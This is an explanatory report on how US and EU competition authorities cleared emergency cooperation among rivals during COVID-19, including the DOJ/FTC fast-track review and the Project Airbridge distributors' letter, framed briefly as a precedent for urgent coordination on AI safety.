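# COVID-19 emergency antitrust clearance and what it shows about urgent AI safety coordination

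## Why did companies fighting COVID-19 need antitrust advice?

Antitrust law, which Europeans call competition law, limits the agreements rival companies may make, mainly to stop them from colluding against their customers, for instance by agreeing on a common price. In the spring of 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, governments wanted some rivals to cooperate. Competition authorities in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and elsewhere told companies how they could work together on medicines and medical supplies without breaking the law, and they cleared some projects within days. The US authorities are the Antitrust Division of the Department of Justice (DOJ) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and the main EU authority is the European Commission, the Union's executive body.

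### The shortages of March 2020

At the beginning of March, the World Health Organization (WHO) asked industry and governments to raise output of protective equipment by 40 per cent, according to the World Economic Forum's *Panic buying of face masks and other supplies* (2020). 1TV's *Shortage of personal protective equipment endangering health workers worldwide* reports that the WHO put the world's monthly need at about 89 million medical masks, 76 million examination gloves and 1.6 million goggles. The WHO blamed the supply disruption on rising demand, panic buying, hoarding and misuse.

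Within three weeks, the request for a 40 per cent increase looked modest. On 20 March, *Protective Equipment Manufacturing Must Increase By 80-100 Times During COVID-19 Pandemic* (Ren, 2020) reported a WHO projection of health workers' needs that implied the increase in its title. The two figures probably don't measure exactly the same thing. Still, existing makers might be able to raise output by 40 per cent by adding shifts, while even a tenth of the later increase would require factories that had never made masks. On 27 March, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the head of the WHO, called the shortage one of the most urgent threats to saving lives, according to *'Chronic' global shortage of virus protective gear 'urgent threat'* (Medical Xpress, 2020). Three days later, he said he had raised the matter with G20 trade ministers, and he called on governments to work with companies to increase production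 (UN News, 2020).

Hospital medicines were also running short. The European Commission's *Temporary Framework for assessing antitrust issues related to business cooperation* (2020), adopted on 8 April, reported that many EU member states already lacked medicines for COVID-19 patients or expected to lack them very soon. The Commission attributed the shortages mainly to the jump in demand. Stockpiling throughout the distribution chain, factory lockdowns, closed borders and export bans made them worse.

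Much of what would have helped required companies to work together. A drug maker knows its own stocks and orders but not those of its rivals. If every maker sees a shortage of the same drug and switches its lines to that drug, hospitals end up with plenty of it and too little of something else. The European Commission described this risk. It also noted that a plant produces more when it makes one medicine than when it keeps switching, because each switch means stopping to clean the machinery. To get that gain, companies have to settle who makes what, without specialising so far that hospitals depend on one site. Moving stock to where patients need it requires someone to know how much each company holds. Companies could also save scarce lorries and aircraft by arranging transport for raw materials together.

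In the United States, the DOJ and FTC similarly foresaw health care facilities working together to supply communities without immediate access to protective equipment, and businesses temporarily combining production or distribution networks to handle goods they had not traditionally made or sold. The agencies described both in their *Joint Antitrust Statement Regarding COVID-19*, issued on 24 March 2020.

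An antitrust lawyer would hesitate over nearly all of this. When rivals decide together who will make which drug or serve which hospital, they look like a cartel dividing up a market.

### What US law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the basis of American law on agreements between companies, prohibits any contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade or commerce" (U.S. Code, 2017). Read literally, this would outlaw much ordinary business, since even two people who form a partnership restrain trade between themselves in some sense. The Supreme Court therefore decided long ago that the Act prohibits only unreasonable restraints, as the FTC explains in its guide to the antitrust laws.

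Price fixing, bid rigging and the division of markets between competitors are per se violations, meaning they count as unreasonable without further inquiry. Companies cannot defend such an agreement by showing that the price was fair or the purpose good. Most other agreements between competitors, normally including joint research, fall under the rule of reason, which tests their overall effect on competition. The FTC looks at the nature of the agreement, the harm that could arise from it, and whether the companies reasonably need it to achieve some benefit to competition. The FTC accepts that many dealings among competitors benefit competition, but it also warns that the inquiry often depends heavily on the facts, which makes the outcome hard to predict. DOJ and the FTC had explained both tests at length in their *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors* (2000), which was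 the standard reference in 2020 but which the agencies have since withdrawn.

A court could see a pandemic project as either an illegal restraint or a legitimate collaboration. Suppose two distributors agree that one will supply gloves to hospitals in the north of a state and the other to hospitals in the south. Taken alone, the agreement divides a market, but as one term of a temporary joint delivery effort it might well pass as reasonably necessary. The distributors' lawyers have to guess which description a court would accept, and a wrong guess could expose their clients to criminal charges. In its manual for federal prosecutors, DOJ reserves those charges for "naked" or per se restraints, meaning agreements that do little except suppress competition. A convicted company faces a fine of up to $100 million, or twice the conspirators' gain or the victims' loss if that is more. An individual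 faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison.

Prosecutors probably would not have indicted a distributor for getting gloves to a hospital in April 2020, but others could still sue. The FTC explains that it can challenge the same conduct under its own statute, that most states have their own antitrust laws, and that private parties who have been harmed can claim three times their loss. A customer who paid more for gloves in 2020 could bring such a claim after the emergency had passed, when a court might judge the arrangement less favorably.

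Exchanging information can weaken competition even when companies agree on nothing else. Competitively sensitive information is company data, such as prices, costs, capacity or plans, that could help rivals align their conduct. A seller who learns that its main rival has no spare capacity can raise its price without losing customers to that rival. If each seller also knows what the other plans to charge next month, both can raise prices without ever agreeing to do so. The DOJ and FTC therefore distinguish technical know-how, which collaborators may often need to share, from company-specific data about prices, wages, outputs or costs.

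A company that knows how to make masks from unusual cloth can teach a rival the method with little legal risk. Sharing company data carries more risk, but in a shortage a relief effort most needs that data, such as where existing masks are and how many more each plant could make by Friday. A common remedy is for an outsider, such as a trade association, to collect each company's figures and share only the totals. Companies that ask DOJ about a planned information exchange have to describe any such safeguards. Totals can show that a region lacks gloves, but a distributor can't use them to find out which rival has a spare pallet.

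### Article 101 and self-assessment

The European rule is Article 101 in the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union*. Its first paragraph bans agreements between companies that may affect trade between member states and whose object or effect is to prevent, restrict or distort competition. Its examples include fixing prices, sharing markets or sources of supply, and limiting or controlling "production, markets, technical development, or investment". Under the second paragraph, a banned agreement is automatically void, so no party can enforce it.

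The third paragraph contains an exception, and an agreement has to meet four conditions to benefit from it:

- it improves the production or distribution of goods, or promotes technical or economic progress;
- consumers receive a fair share of the benefit;
- it imposes no restriction on the companies that those aims do not require;
- it does not let the companies eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

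A plan to split the production of scarce medicines could plausibly meet all four conditions. It would raise output, patients would get the drugs, and competition would survive as long as the plan was narrow and ended with the shortage. But in 2020 the European Commission would not ordinarily confirm this in advance. Companies could once notify the Commission of an agreement and receive an individual exemption. The member states' governments, acting through the Council of the European Union, ended that system with *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (2002). Under the regulation, an agreement that meets the conditions of the third paragraph is lawful without a prior decision. The regulation has applied since 1 May 2004, according to Parltrack, a database of EU legislative files.

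Since then companies have had to judge for themselves, with the help of published guidelines, whether their agreements comply with antitrust law. Lawyers call this self-assessment. In an emergency, it lets a company that is sure of its legal position start the same day. A company in doubt has to bear the risk of being wrong, and companies that plan to coordinate production with their closest rivals are normally in doubt. The Commission relaxed its practice in April 2020, when it issued its first comfort letter in almost 20 years, as the law firm Morgan Lewis noted. A comfort letter is an informal written assurance about a particular project. Self-assessment seems likely to last. The Commission planned to propose a revision of the regulation in the third quarter of 2026, according to MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025), but the International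 Chamber of Commerce wrote in its *Response to the European Commission Public Consultation* that it understood the Commission to be keeping the existing logic.

### Asking the US agencies first

American companies do not need permission to cooperate either, but they have long been able to ask for an opinion. DOJ's version is the business review letter, in which the Antitrust Division states whether it currently intends to challenge conduct a company has described. Under the DOJ's *Antitrust Division Business Review Procedure*, the Division considers only proposed conduct and may decline a request. Companies must disclose everything relevant, including any side understandings reached orally. The letter covers only the parties that joined the request, and it must be signed, so companies cannot rely on an official's encouragement over the phone. The Division also makes the request and its reply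 public, although companies can ask it to delay releasing some material.

The DOJ's *What Is A Business Review?* lists extensive information that companies planning a joint venture can submit to speed up their request, including the competitive importance of every firm in the market, the ten largest customers with an estimate of their purchases, and business plans from the two years before the venture. In return, the DOJ's Antitrust Division will try to answer within 60 to 90 days, which it calls a target, not a deadline. Replies have often taken longer. The law firm Lathrop GPM found that response times since 2015 ranged from nearly three months to close to a year, and *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice?* (2026), a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives three to six months as a general rule. The Division received fewer than five requests a year from 2009 to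 2019. The programme was dormant from 2021 until 8 July 2026, when a senior Division official announced its return.

The FTC's counterpart is the advisory opinion, which its staff usually write. The commissioners issued nine of the more than 100 opinions on health care since 1982, according to the FTC's *Guidance From Staff of the Bureau of Competition's Health Care Division*. Some opinions took weeks, but the staff describe "at least several months" as more typical. They also warn that the process suits cases with fairly clear market facts, and that they may be unable to answer when the outcome depends on a detailed study of market power.

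Neither procedure suited the conditions of March 2020. Even a fairly quick review took three months, and by the WHO's estimate the world needed about 267 million masks in that length of time. A company also could not sensibly start work and request an opinion at the same time. The FTC staff will not give an opinion on conduct that has already started, and the agency may open an investigation if a request describes continuing conduct that raises concerns. Delay also makes an opinion less useful, because the opinion applies only to the facts in the request. Estimates of need could multiply within three weeks, so a plan drawn up in March would hardly describe what the companies were doing by June.

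The DOJ and FTC said in their joint statement that these reviews generally took several months. For COVID-19 requests about public health and safety, they aimed to respond within seven days of receiving all the necessary information. The standard advice was still to be cautious. In an article about the new procedure, the law firm Nixon Peabody (2020) told businesses not to enter into arrangements with competitors prematurely and to consult antitrust counsel first.

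### Guidance, clearance and exemption

An authority can reassure companies in ways that have quite different legal effects, and people often confuse them. The example of the two glove distributors makes the differences easier to see.

Guidance explains how existing law applies to a general type of conduct. If DOJ and the FTC publish a statement that temporary joint distribution of medical supplies may be a necessary response to an emergency, distributors get some reassurance immediately. But the statement doesn't change the law, and distributors must still decide for themselves whether their plan fits the description.

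Clearance concerns a particular project. The distributors describe their plan, and the authority states that it does not currently intend to challenge it. Business review letters, favourable FTC advisory opinions and the European Commission's comfort letters are all forms of clearance. Clearance is valuable because it removes the most likely opponent for as long as the authority keeps to its view and the facts stay as the companies described them. DOJ can still sue later if it decides that the public interest requires it, although it has never brought a criminal case against companies that made full and true disclosure. Clearance is not a court ruling or a grant of immunity, so a hospital that believes it overpaid for gloves can still sue the distributors.

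An exemption, or waiver, changes the companies' legal liability. Congress might pass a statute giving the distributors a defence against any antitrust suit, or a minister with the necessary powers might exclude their type of agreement from the ban. The hospital's claim would then fail, or at least face a serious obstacle, whatever the competition authority thought of the plan. An exemption therefore protects companies better than clearance does, but it is riskier for others, because people harmed by the agreement may have no remedy.

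The episode matters again in 2026 because AI developers say safety work may need rivals to coordinate fast, and their lawyers face the same two bodies of law. In September 2026, the head of the AI company Anthropic asked for an exemption in the form of a narrow antitrust waiver, whereas DOJ and the FTC had offered guidance and a quicker route to clearance in their joint statement of March 2020.

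## What did the US agencies promise in March 2020?

In their joint statement, DOJ and the FTC set up a faster version of the business review letter and the staff advisory opinion for companies that could wait about a week for an answer on their own project. They accepted that other companies might "need to act immediately" and gave them general guidance. The law firm Crowell & Moring pointed out in *DOJ & FTC Facilitate Lawful Collaborations to Respond to COVID-19* (2020) that a company whose plan fitted existing guidance could simply go ahead.

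### The seven-day clock

The agencies wrote that they would "aim" to respond within seven days to requests about public health and safety. For other COVID-19 requests, they promised only to respond "expeditiously". The seven days was a target, but the Justice Department announced in its press release that the agencies "will" respond within that time, and some lawyers took this as a firm commitment. The Department went back to calling it an "aim" when it announced one of its first clearances in April.

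The choice of verb probably mattered less to applicants than when the seven days began. They began once the agency had everything it needed, and an applicant could not be sure when that was. In *US Antitrust* (2020), the law firm Arnold & Porter warned clients that the agencies often ask further questions, which made a decision within seven days of first contact unlikely. The firm also recalled that after Hurricanes Katrina and Rita, in 2005, the agencies had promised to answer business review requests within five days of receipt. A company could work out that deadline from the date it sent its letter.

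A request from the summer of 2020 illustrates the difference. On 15 July, the law firm Covington wrote to DOJ for the drug maker Eli Lilly and five other companies, which wanted to exchange information about factories that could make antibody treatments for COVID-19. DOJ replied on 23 July, eight days later. Yet in its *Spotlight on Response to COVID-19*, DOJ reported that staff had concluded each of its six expedited reviews within the seven-day target. The most likely explanation is that DOJ was still missing some information on 15 July, though the dates alone don't prove it.

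Other applicants received answers within seven days. The drug wholesaler AmerisourceBergen applied on 14 April 2020, and DOJ released its answer on 20 April, according to McDermott's *DOJ Will Not Challenge COVID-19 Response Distribution Collaboration* (2020). A group of blood plasma companies applied through the law firm Simpson Thacher on 5 January 2021 and received DOJ's answer on 12 January.

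DOJ also made a concession that was not in the joint statement. The antibody makers had already begun part of their cooperation when they applied, which would normally have ruled out a review, but DOJ accepted their request, citing the national emergency.

### What a request had to contain

Companies applied to DOJ by email. They had to explain how their project related to COVID-19 and why they were proposing it, give the name of someone DOJ could contact, and supply:

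- the names of the participants;
- the products or services the project would cover;
- how long it would last and which area it would serve;
- any contracts or other arrangements among the participants, with copies of the documents;
- the names of the major expected customers;
- any available information about the competitive importance of other suppliers.

An official could use these facts to make a first assessment of the risk to competition. Companies have less time to exploit an arrangement that ends when the shortage does, and it is harder to overcharge customers who can turn to other suppliers.

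The list was short by DOJ's usual standards. Applicants had to name their customers but not estimate those customers' purchases, and they had to provide only the information they already had about rival suppliers. They could send additional material by email or, if DOJ agreed, give it orally. The FTC seems to have reduced its paperwork less. According to Arnold & Porter, it kept its existing requirements for staff opinions and also required applicants to explain the link to COVID-19.

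DOJ's answer lasted one year. If the companies needed longer to deal with COVID-19 or its aftermath, they could use the same fast process to ask DOJ to repeat that it did not intend to challenge them. The FTC set the same one-year limit but indicated that it would probably stand by an opinion if pandemic conditions continued, as Arnold & Porter reported.

When the year ran out, the companies no longer had a current assurance from the agency and had to rely on their own lawyers' judgement again, though the project did not become illegal. This would matter little to a distributor supplying gloves during a shortage of a few months. It would matter more to a company deciding whether to build a factory with a rival, because the company would have to commit its money before knowing whether DOJ would renew the letter. The agencies did promise to process such ventures' filings faster under the National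 Cooperative Research and Production Act, which can limit the damages a joint venture has to pay.

### Five examples of lawful cooperation

For companies that could not wait even a week, the agencies gave five examples, all from older sources, of conduct that the antitrust laws would generally allow. Joint research and the sharing of know-how came from the 2000 guidelines on collaborations among competitors. Two health care examples came from the agencies' *Statements of Antitrust Enforcement Policy in Health Care* (1996), on cooperation among hospitals, doctors and other providers. The lobbying example came from *Noerr*, a 1961 Supreme Court decision.

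| Conduct | The agencies' position in March 2020 | Older source |
|---|---|---|
| Joint research and development | Typically benefits competition | 2000 guidelines |
| Sharing technical know-how, as opposed to company data on prices, wages, output or costs | May be necessary for a collaboration to achieve its benefits | 2000 guidelines |
| Suggested standards for managing patients, developed by health care providers | No challenge except in extraordinary circumstances | 1996 statements |
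| Joint purchasing by health care providers | Most arrangements raise no concern | 1996 statements |
| Lobbying over federal emergency powers, including industry meetings with officials | Generally lawful as long as companies merely ask the government to act | *Noerr* (1961) |

Companies could have done all of this before the pandemic. The repetition may still have helped people who didn't know about the 1996 statements, such as a hospital purchasing manager wondering whether she could order masks together with another hospital. Lawyers who knew the older documents learned little. In *Antitrust and COVID-19*, the law firm Perkins Coie concluded that the joint statement offered only one new form of relief, the commitment to take "exigent circumstances" into account.

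The five examples also left out much of the cooperation needed in a shortage, such as mask makers telling each other how much stock they hold, or distributors agreeing which of them will supply which hospitals. The example about know-how was, if anything, discouraging, because the agencies contrasted technical knowledge with data on output. The examples did cover rivals who jointly asked the government to organise deliveries, but rivals who organised deliveries among themselves had to rely on other parts of the joint statement for reassurance.

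### What "exigent circumstances" added

The agencies wrote that they would "account for exigent circumstances", meaning urgent conditions, when they evaluated efforts to address the spread of COVID-19 and its aftermath. They foresaw health care facilities supplying jointly and businesses temporarily combining production or distribution. They said such efforts "may be a necessary response" that gave Americans products they might not otherwise get, provided the efforts were limited in duration and necessary to help the people affected.

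Law firms disagreed about how much assurance this gave. Arnold & Porter told clients that the agencies were unlikely to act against such collaborations. Crowell & Moring thought the passage suggested that extensive cooperation in production and distribution might be lawful, apparently even between direct competitors. Perkins Coie complained that the agencies had not clearly defined exigent circumstances, given any examples for other industries, or explained how urgency would affect the choice between the per se rule and the rule of reason.

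That choice could decide whether a relief project is legal. Under the per se rule, the two glove distributors who divide a state between them couldn't defend their agreement by showing that hospitals urgently needed gloves. Perkins Coie saw a strong argument for applying the rule of reason to genuine relief efforts, even when companies divided up products, customers or regions. But it warned that a court might not agree, and that companies could lose under the rule of reason too.

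The more generous reading was a reasonable forecast of what DOJ and the FTC would do. But Perkins Coie's reading describes the law better, because the agencies could promise to consider urgency in their own decisions but could not tell a court which test to apply.

DOJ's letter to the antibody makers suggests how officials used the concept. They applied the ordinary rule of reason, but the emergency strengthened the companies' case because officials counted the immediate need for treatments, and the small number of factories able to make them, in the project's favour. They also borrowed the joint statement's phrase about products "that might not be available otherwise". However, the letter concerned an exchange of information, which usually falls under the rule of reason anyway, so it does not settle the glove distributors' problem.

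### The warning about collusion

The agencies also warned companies against using the pandemic "to subvert competition or prey on vulnerable Americans". They were ready to bring civil cases over agreements that raised prices, lowered wages, cut output or reduced quality, and over monopolists' attempts to exclude rivals. DOJ would prosecute criminal violations, which typically involve fixing prices or wages, rigging bids or allocating markets.

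The agencies accepted that businesses might need to combine their distribution networks, but they still listed market allocation as a crime. They did not explain how to tell the two apart. A careful lawyer would have told the glove distributors to keep the arrangement short, show why hospitals needed it, and ask the agencies first through the seven-day procedure.

Three weeks later, on 13 April 2020, the agencies issued a second joint statement, this time warning against collusion that harms workers (Mayer Brown, *US Antitrust Agencies Remind Parties That Collusion in Labor Markets*, 2020). According to the Justice Department's press release, the agencies were watching for employers, staffing companies and recruiters who colluded over pay, benefits, hours or hiring. The workers they wanted to protect included doctors, nurses and warehouse workers. Companies that agreed on wages, or agreed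 not to hire each other's staff, risked criminal prosecution. The FTC added that an employer who invited a rival to collude could face a civil case even if the rival refused.

Mayer Brown found the new statement consistent with the agencies' earlier assurances of substantial latitude for efforts against COVID-19. Two hospitals could therefore still buy ventilators together, but they could not agree on what to pay nurses.

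### The agencies withdraw the older guidance

Four of the five examples relied on documents that the agencies later withdrew. The Justice Department withdrew the 1996 health care statements on 3 February 2023, explaining that health care had changed a great deal since the 1990s and that the statements had become "overly permissive" on subjects such as information sharing.

The FTC followed in July 2023 by a 3–0 vote. Its main specific complaint concerned the "safety zone" for information exchanges, the conditions under which the agencies would normally not challenge an exchange. In *Federal Trade Commission Withdraws Healthcare Enforcement Policy Statements*, the FTC objected that companies had relied on the zone in industries the agencies never meant it to cover, and had used it to share wage and benefit data with other employers. The agencies had themselves referred businesses to an FTC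 article on safety zones in March 2020.

The Justice Department and FTC withdrew the 2000 guidelines on 11 December 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC, DOJ Withdraw Guidance for Collaboration Among Competitors* (2024), published the next day. The agencies explained in *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Withdraw Guidelines for Collaboration Among Competitors* that courts had decided many important cases since 2000 and that the guidelines relied partly on policies no longer in effect, including an earlier version of the health care statements. They also feared that the guidelines created safe harbours with no basis in the antitrust statutes, and noted that the guidelines did not address newer technologies such as artificial intelligence and pricing algorithms.

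The FTC voted 3–2 to approve the withdrawal, with Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissenting. According to Global Compliance News, both criticised the timing because a new administration was about to take office. In February 2026, the agencies opened an inquiry into possible new guidelines, Mondaq reported.

Withdrawing the guidelines did not make joint research illegal. DOJ and the FTC conceded that parts of them might still describe the law accurately, and told companies to consult the statutes and court decisions instead. They also said the withdrawal did not affect other guidance that cited the guidelines, which appears to include the joint statement. But a lawyer who wants to reuse the reasoning of 2020 now has to find other authority for the steps that relied on the guidelines. In the antibody letter, for example, DOJ cited the 2000 guidelines throughout its legal analysis.

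The fast-track procedure may never have formally ended. The agencies called it temporary but set no closing date in the joint statement. DOJ's page, last updated in May 2025, was still online in September 2026 with the email address and filing instructions, and it carried no notice of closure. The procedure covered only public health projects related to the coronavirus, so companies facing a different emergency would need the agencies to create a new procedure.

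## How did five medical distributors get cleared in five days?

McKesson, Cardinal Health, Owens & Minor, Medline and Henry Schein were the first companies to get an answer through the fast-track procedure. All five are large American distributors that buy medical supplies from manufacturers and sell them to hospitals, clinics and nursing homes. They wrote to DOJ on 30 March 2020 and received their business review letter on 4 April. Makan Delrahim, then head of DOJ's Antitrust Division, signed the letter and applauded his staff for their speed, according to Law360's *DOJ OKs Medical Supply Partnership For COVID-19 Response*.

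The distributors had an advantage few other applicants could match, because they were working with the federal government on an airlift of medical supplies and DOJ's own antitrust lawyers were already attending the meetings. Delrahim relied on both facts, so only part of his reasoning applies to companies that cooperate without a government agency.

### How Project Airbridge worked

By late March, the distributors had been asking federal officials for direction for about two months. Carolyn Maloney, the Democratic chair of the House Committee on Oversight and Reform, collected their accounts that summer. In *Information Provided by Medical Distribution Companies on Challenges*, Maloney (2020) reported that the distributors had repeatedly asked which customers to supply first when there wasn't enough for everyone. On 28 March, their trade association, the Health Industry Distributors Association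 (HIDA), urged the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to name the priority places itself, arguing that only the federal government had the data and authority to choose.

A list from FEMA would also reduce the distributors' antitrust risk. A distributor may decide on its own which customers to serve first, but if five distributors make that decision together, they come close to dividing up the market. If FEMA decides, they have much less to agree on among themselves.

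The first plane from Shanghai landed in New York the next day with nearly 2 million masks and gowns, more than 10 million gloves and over 70,000 thermometers. By sea, such a shipment could take 30 days or more, according to HIDA's *Medical Products Distributors Partner With Government To Airlift Critical Supplies*, and lorries then had to carry it across the country. At a White House meeting with the distributors, President Trump announced the project's name, Airbridge, and a plan for 51 flights.

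The distributors paid for the goods in full, and the government paid for the flights, which cost an average of $750,000 to $800,000 each, Good Morning America reported. In exchange, the distributors agreed to sell half of the supplies in COVID-19 hotspots. Federal health officials identified the hotspots, and the distributors sold the other half to their own customers, according to the American Hospital Association's *FEMA’s Project Air Bridge delivers critical medical equipment to hotspots*. The distributors therefore still owned the goods and competed with each other to sell them.

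FEMA also chose who could take part. Cardinal Health (2020) told senators that the six distributors FEMA selected covered about 90 per cent of the supply chain for American hospitals and other clinical settings. The sixth, Concordance Healthcare Solutions, joined on 29 April. In the Los Angeles Times' *Trump plan for coronavirus supplies yields payoff for favored companies* (2020), an executive at a smaller company called the arrangement unfair, noting that air freight could add 10 per cent or more to the price of supplies for firms that had to pay for it themselves. The large distributors gained a cost advantage over these smaller rivals, but FEMA had made the selection, so they had not agreed among themselves to shut anyone out.

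### What the distributors wanted to do together

The five companies described their plan in a joint letter, McKesson's *Urgent COVID-19-Related Request for a Business Review Letter* (2020). At the direction of FEMA, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and other agencies, they would help clear bottlenecks at foreign suppliers, find and vet new factories, watch for places where demand was rising, and speed up deliveries to hotspots. They would also help officials understand and negotiate competitive prices, provide the data the agencies needed, and do related work as directed.

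Each company could do much of this by talking only to FEMA. But the distributors added that, to be effective, they would sometimes need to work together without an official on the call or copied into the emails. This was the delicate part of the request, because a conversation among five rivals about who has gloves and who needs them can easily turn to prices, and nobody from the government would be there to stop it.

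The distributors had also already started the work, but Delrahim (2020) considered their request anyway, the same concession DOJ made to the antibody makers in July. He then assessed the work according to how closely the government controlled it.

### Work that FEMA directed and supervised

Federal agencies are not subject to the antitrust laws. Courts have extended this immunity to private companies when an agreement with a federal agency or a clearly defined federal policy compels them to cooperate, and a federal agency supervises what they do. Delrahim took this test from decisions of federal appeals courts, including *Byers v. Intuit* (2010). He also cited a leading antitrust treatise, which looks at how far the agency asserts "plenary control" over the company.

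Delrahim described the federal policy at length. On 18 March, President Trump had given the Secretary of HHS power under the Defense Production Act to set national priorities for medical supplies and control their distribution. FEMA could coordinate disaster relief by private organisations, and a 2002 statute required its parent department to use private networks in major disasters as far as practicable.

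Delrahim concluded that deliveries to hotspots met both conditions. The distributors would act under agreements with FEMA, and FEMA and its agents would actively direct and supervise them. They would make any decision about prices, output or allocation only at FEMA's direction. His reasoning also covered supplies that the distributors passed to one another on terms they had agreed with FEMA. He had no concern about data that each company sent separately to FEMA at the agency's request.

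Companies with this immunity don't have to show that their cooperation does more good than harm. Under Delrahim's reasoning, DOJ would not object if FEMA told one of the two glove distributors to supply the north of a state and the other to supply the south, and supervised the deliveries.

How far this argument protected the Airbridge distributors depends on how much FEMA directed what they did. The companies gave Maloney's staff copies of their agreement with FEMA and its parent department, the Department of Homeland Security. The agreement left the companies a good deal of freedom. They had to sell at least half of the airlifted goods to existing customers in places the government named, but they largely chose the buyers within those places, and they could sell the other half to anyone. They had to charge a "reasonable" price, defined as what a prudent and competent buyer would pay given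 market conditions, but they told Maloney's staff that they did not have to report their prices. According to Henry Schein, Dennis Robb, the head of HealthTrust Europe, led the daily calls with the major distributors. Robb seems to have been a private volunteer.

Maloney was a critic of the Trump administration, but FEMA officials confirmed to her staff that the government did not direct supplies within hotspots. The Department of Homeland Security inspector general's report, *FEMA Did Not Provide Sufficient Oversight Project Airbridge*, also criticised FEMA's supervision of the project. Government Executive's *Coronavirus Roundup* (2023), citing the audit, reported that FEMA had gone from concept to implementation in about a week. That speed may explain some of the loose supervision.

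None of this shows that the distributors colluded. If McKesson alone decides what to charge a hospital in Queens, that is an ordinary business decision and needs no immunity. The freedom the agreement gave the distributors would have mattered only if they had agreed with each other on prices or customers, and they could hardly have claimed immunity for that, because FEMA had not told them to do it. The immunity was therefore probably narrower in practice than Delrahim's description of FEMA's role suggests.

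### Work that FEMA only requested

FEMA and HHS also asked the distributors for help that no agreement required, such as finding new sources of supply. Medline later told Maloney's staff it had vetted about a dozen potential suppliers, and McKesson said it had inspected several sites and passed on the results.

Delrahim weighed the benefits and harms here rather than relying on immunity. Joint work on finding supplies could give Americans more protective equipment during a shortage that threatened the health of millions, and it might do so faster than each company working alone or only with the agency. The companies had also limited the work to the pandemic, which reduced the risk to competition. He concluded that the benefits outweighed "any hypothetical anticompetitive harm".

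DOJ had a precedent from 1993, when it reviewed a working group formed at HHS's request to help develop tests for smokeless tobacco. It concluded that the group was unlikely to harm competition and would help create a standard test that did not yet exist. An agency's request is some evidence that an agreement has a real benefit, since someone other than the companies wants the work done, but it doesn't make the agreement legal.

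The word "hypothetical" suggests that Delrahim saw little harm to competition to weigh against the public health benefits. A legal commentary on JD Supra complained that DOJ had offered few new insights into how it might weigh the two. That seems fair, because a lawyer couldn't tell from Delrahim's analysis how DOJ would have decided a harder case, such as a joint effort that would bring in more masks but also let the distributors raise their prices by a tenth.

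### Calls and emails without officials

Delrahim accepted that FEMA staff could not join every conversation. He also cleared unsupervised discussions, as long as the companies needed them to carry out FEMA's directions and followed a set of safeguards.

He also considered what would happen if the distributors acted outside that framework. Because they had said they would not discuss competitively sensitive information, he saw no per se violation such as price fixing or market allocation, and applied the rule of reason. The collaboration could bring life-saving goods to market sooner, which made its benefits "unusually strong", and he thought harm unlikely because the work was narrow, temporary and tied to FEMA's mission. He added that he would be concerned if the companies fixed prices or directly exchanged sensitive information about their future plans.

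Delrahim did not discuss the companies' market shares, which would matter a great deal in an ordinary rule-of-reason analysis. Together, the rivals supplied most of the country's hospitals, so customers would have few other suppliers to turn to. He also did not have to decide whether urgency can bring a market division under the rule of reason, because the distributors had promised not to divide markets unless FEMA directed it, and DOJ took them at their word.

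The promises therefore carried much of the weight. The distributors made six, which they agreed to follow at all times:

- They would work together only to further the US government's policy and efforts.
- They would not use the collaboration to raise prices, cut output, reduce quality or otherwise profiteer from COVID-19.
- If the government asked a distributor for competitively sensitive information, that distributor would make all reasonable efforts to share it only with the agency that asked, and not with any competitor.
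- They would work together only for as long as FEMA and other agencies needed help with COVID-19 shortages.
- Once the disruptions were over and the government had disbanded its programmes, they would formally dissolve the collaboration and immediately notify DOJ in writing.
- They would work with DOJ on how to sequester competitively sensitive material from the collaboration, so that nobody could use it afterwards.

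DOJ staff probably obtained some of these commitments during the five-day review. In their letter of 30 March, the distributors had already said that they were not profiteering, would stop when the need ended, and were limiting the work to helping the government. They had not offered to formally dissolve the collaboration or lock away any data. If DOJ did ask for these additions, five days was enough time to improve the project as well as approve it.

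The promise about sensitive information probably did the most to protect competition. FEMA could learn how many gloves each distributor held, and send gloves where hospitals needed them, without any distributor seeing a rival's stocks. But this works only if the agency has the staff and expertise to use the data, and on 27 March HIDA was still teaching FEMA and White House volunteers the basics in a session called "Distribution 101".

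Some of the other promises were vague. The companies promised to sequester the data but left the method to be worked out with DOJ. Their duty to dissolve the collaboration depended on the end of both the COVID-19 disruptions and the government's programmes. FEMA expected the airlift to stop around 30 June 2020, but that would not clearly have triggered the duty.

Companies can lock away documents, but their executives will still remember what they learned and whom they met. Bloomberg Tax's *DOJ Clears Big U.S. PPE Distributors to Cooperate* (2020) raised this problem three days after the letter. It asked whether companies in concentrated markets would learn to coordinate more easily after the crisis, and warned that compliance staff would have to deal with new close relationships at every level. None of the six promises directly addressed this risk.

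### Petitioning immunity and implied immunity

Delrahim added two legal grounds that might protect parts of the work. One was the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, which protects a joint request to the government even if granting it would harm competition. HIDA's letter urging FEMA to choose the priority areas would probably qualify.

The doctrine is less certain when companies deal with the government commercially, because some courts make an exception for these dealings. Distributors that jointly pressed FEMA to accept a certain price might fall within the exception. Delrahim answered with a passage from the same treatise, according to which immunity is more appropriate when officials know about the restraint and make a real policy choice instead of giving in to economic pressure, and when the harm to others comes from the government's decision.

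The other ground was implied immunity. A court may decline to apply the antitrust laws where they would disrupt a system of regulation that Congress has created. If FEMA used its emergency powers to order a distributor to send all its gloves to New York, and antitrust law forbade the distributor from complying, the company could not obey both. Delrahim cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007). He did not find that the distributors' work met all the factors the Court requires, but he thought it met "at least several" of them, including that an agency had authority to regulate the work and was actively using it to direct the distributors.

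He used cautious language for both grounds, which "may" apply to "particular activities". The clearance didn't depend on either of them.

### Why DOJ could answer so quickly

In an ordinary business review, DOJ's staff learn about a project from the companies' documents and from their own inquiries. This time, Antitrust Division lawyers regularly attended meetings about the supply effort and often observed the Airbridge collaboration directly. Delrahim wrote that the facts in the request were consistent with what the lawyers had seen. The distributors had invited the lawyers to their meetings with the agencies and understood that DOJ was also advising FEMA on how to handle the companies' data.

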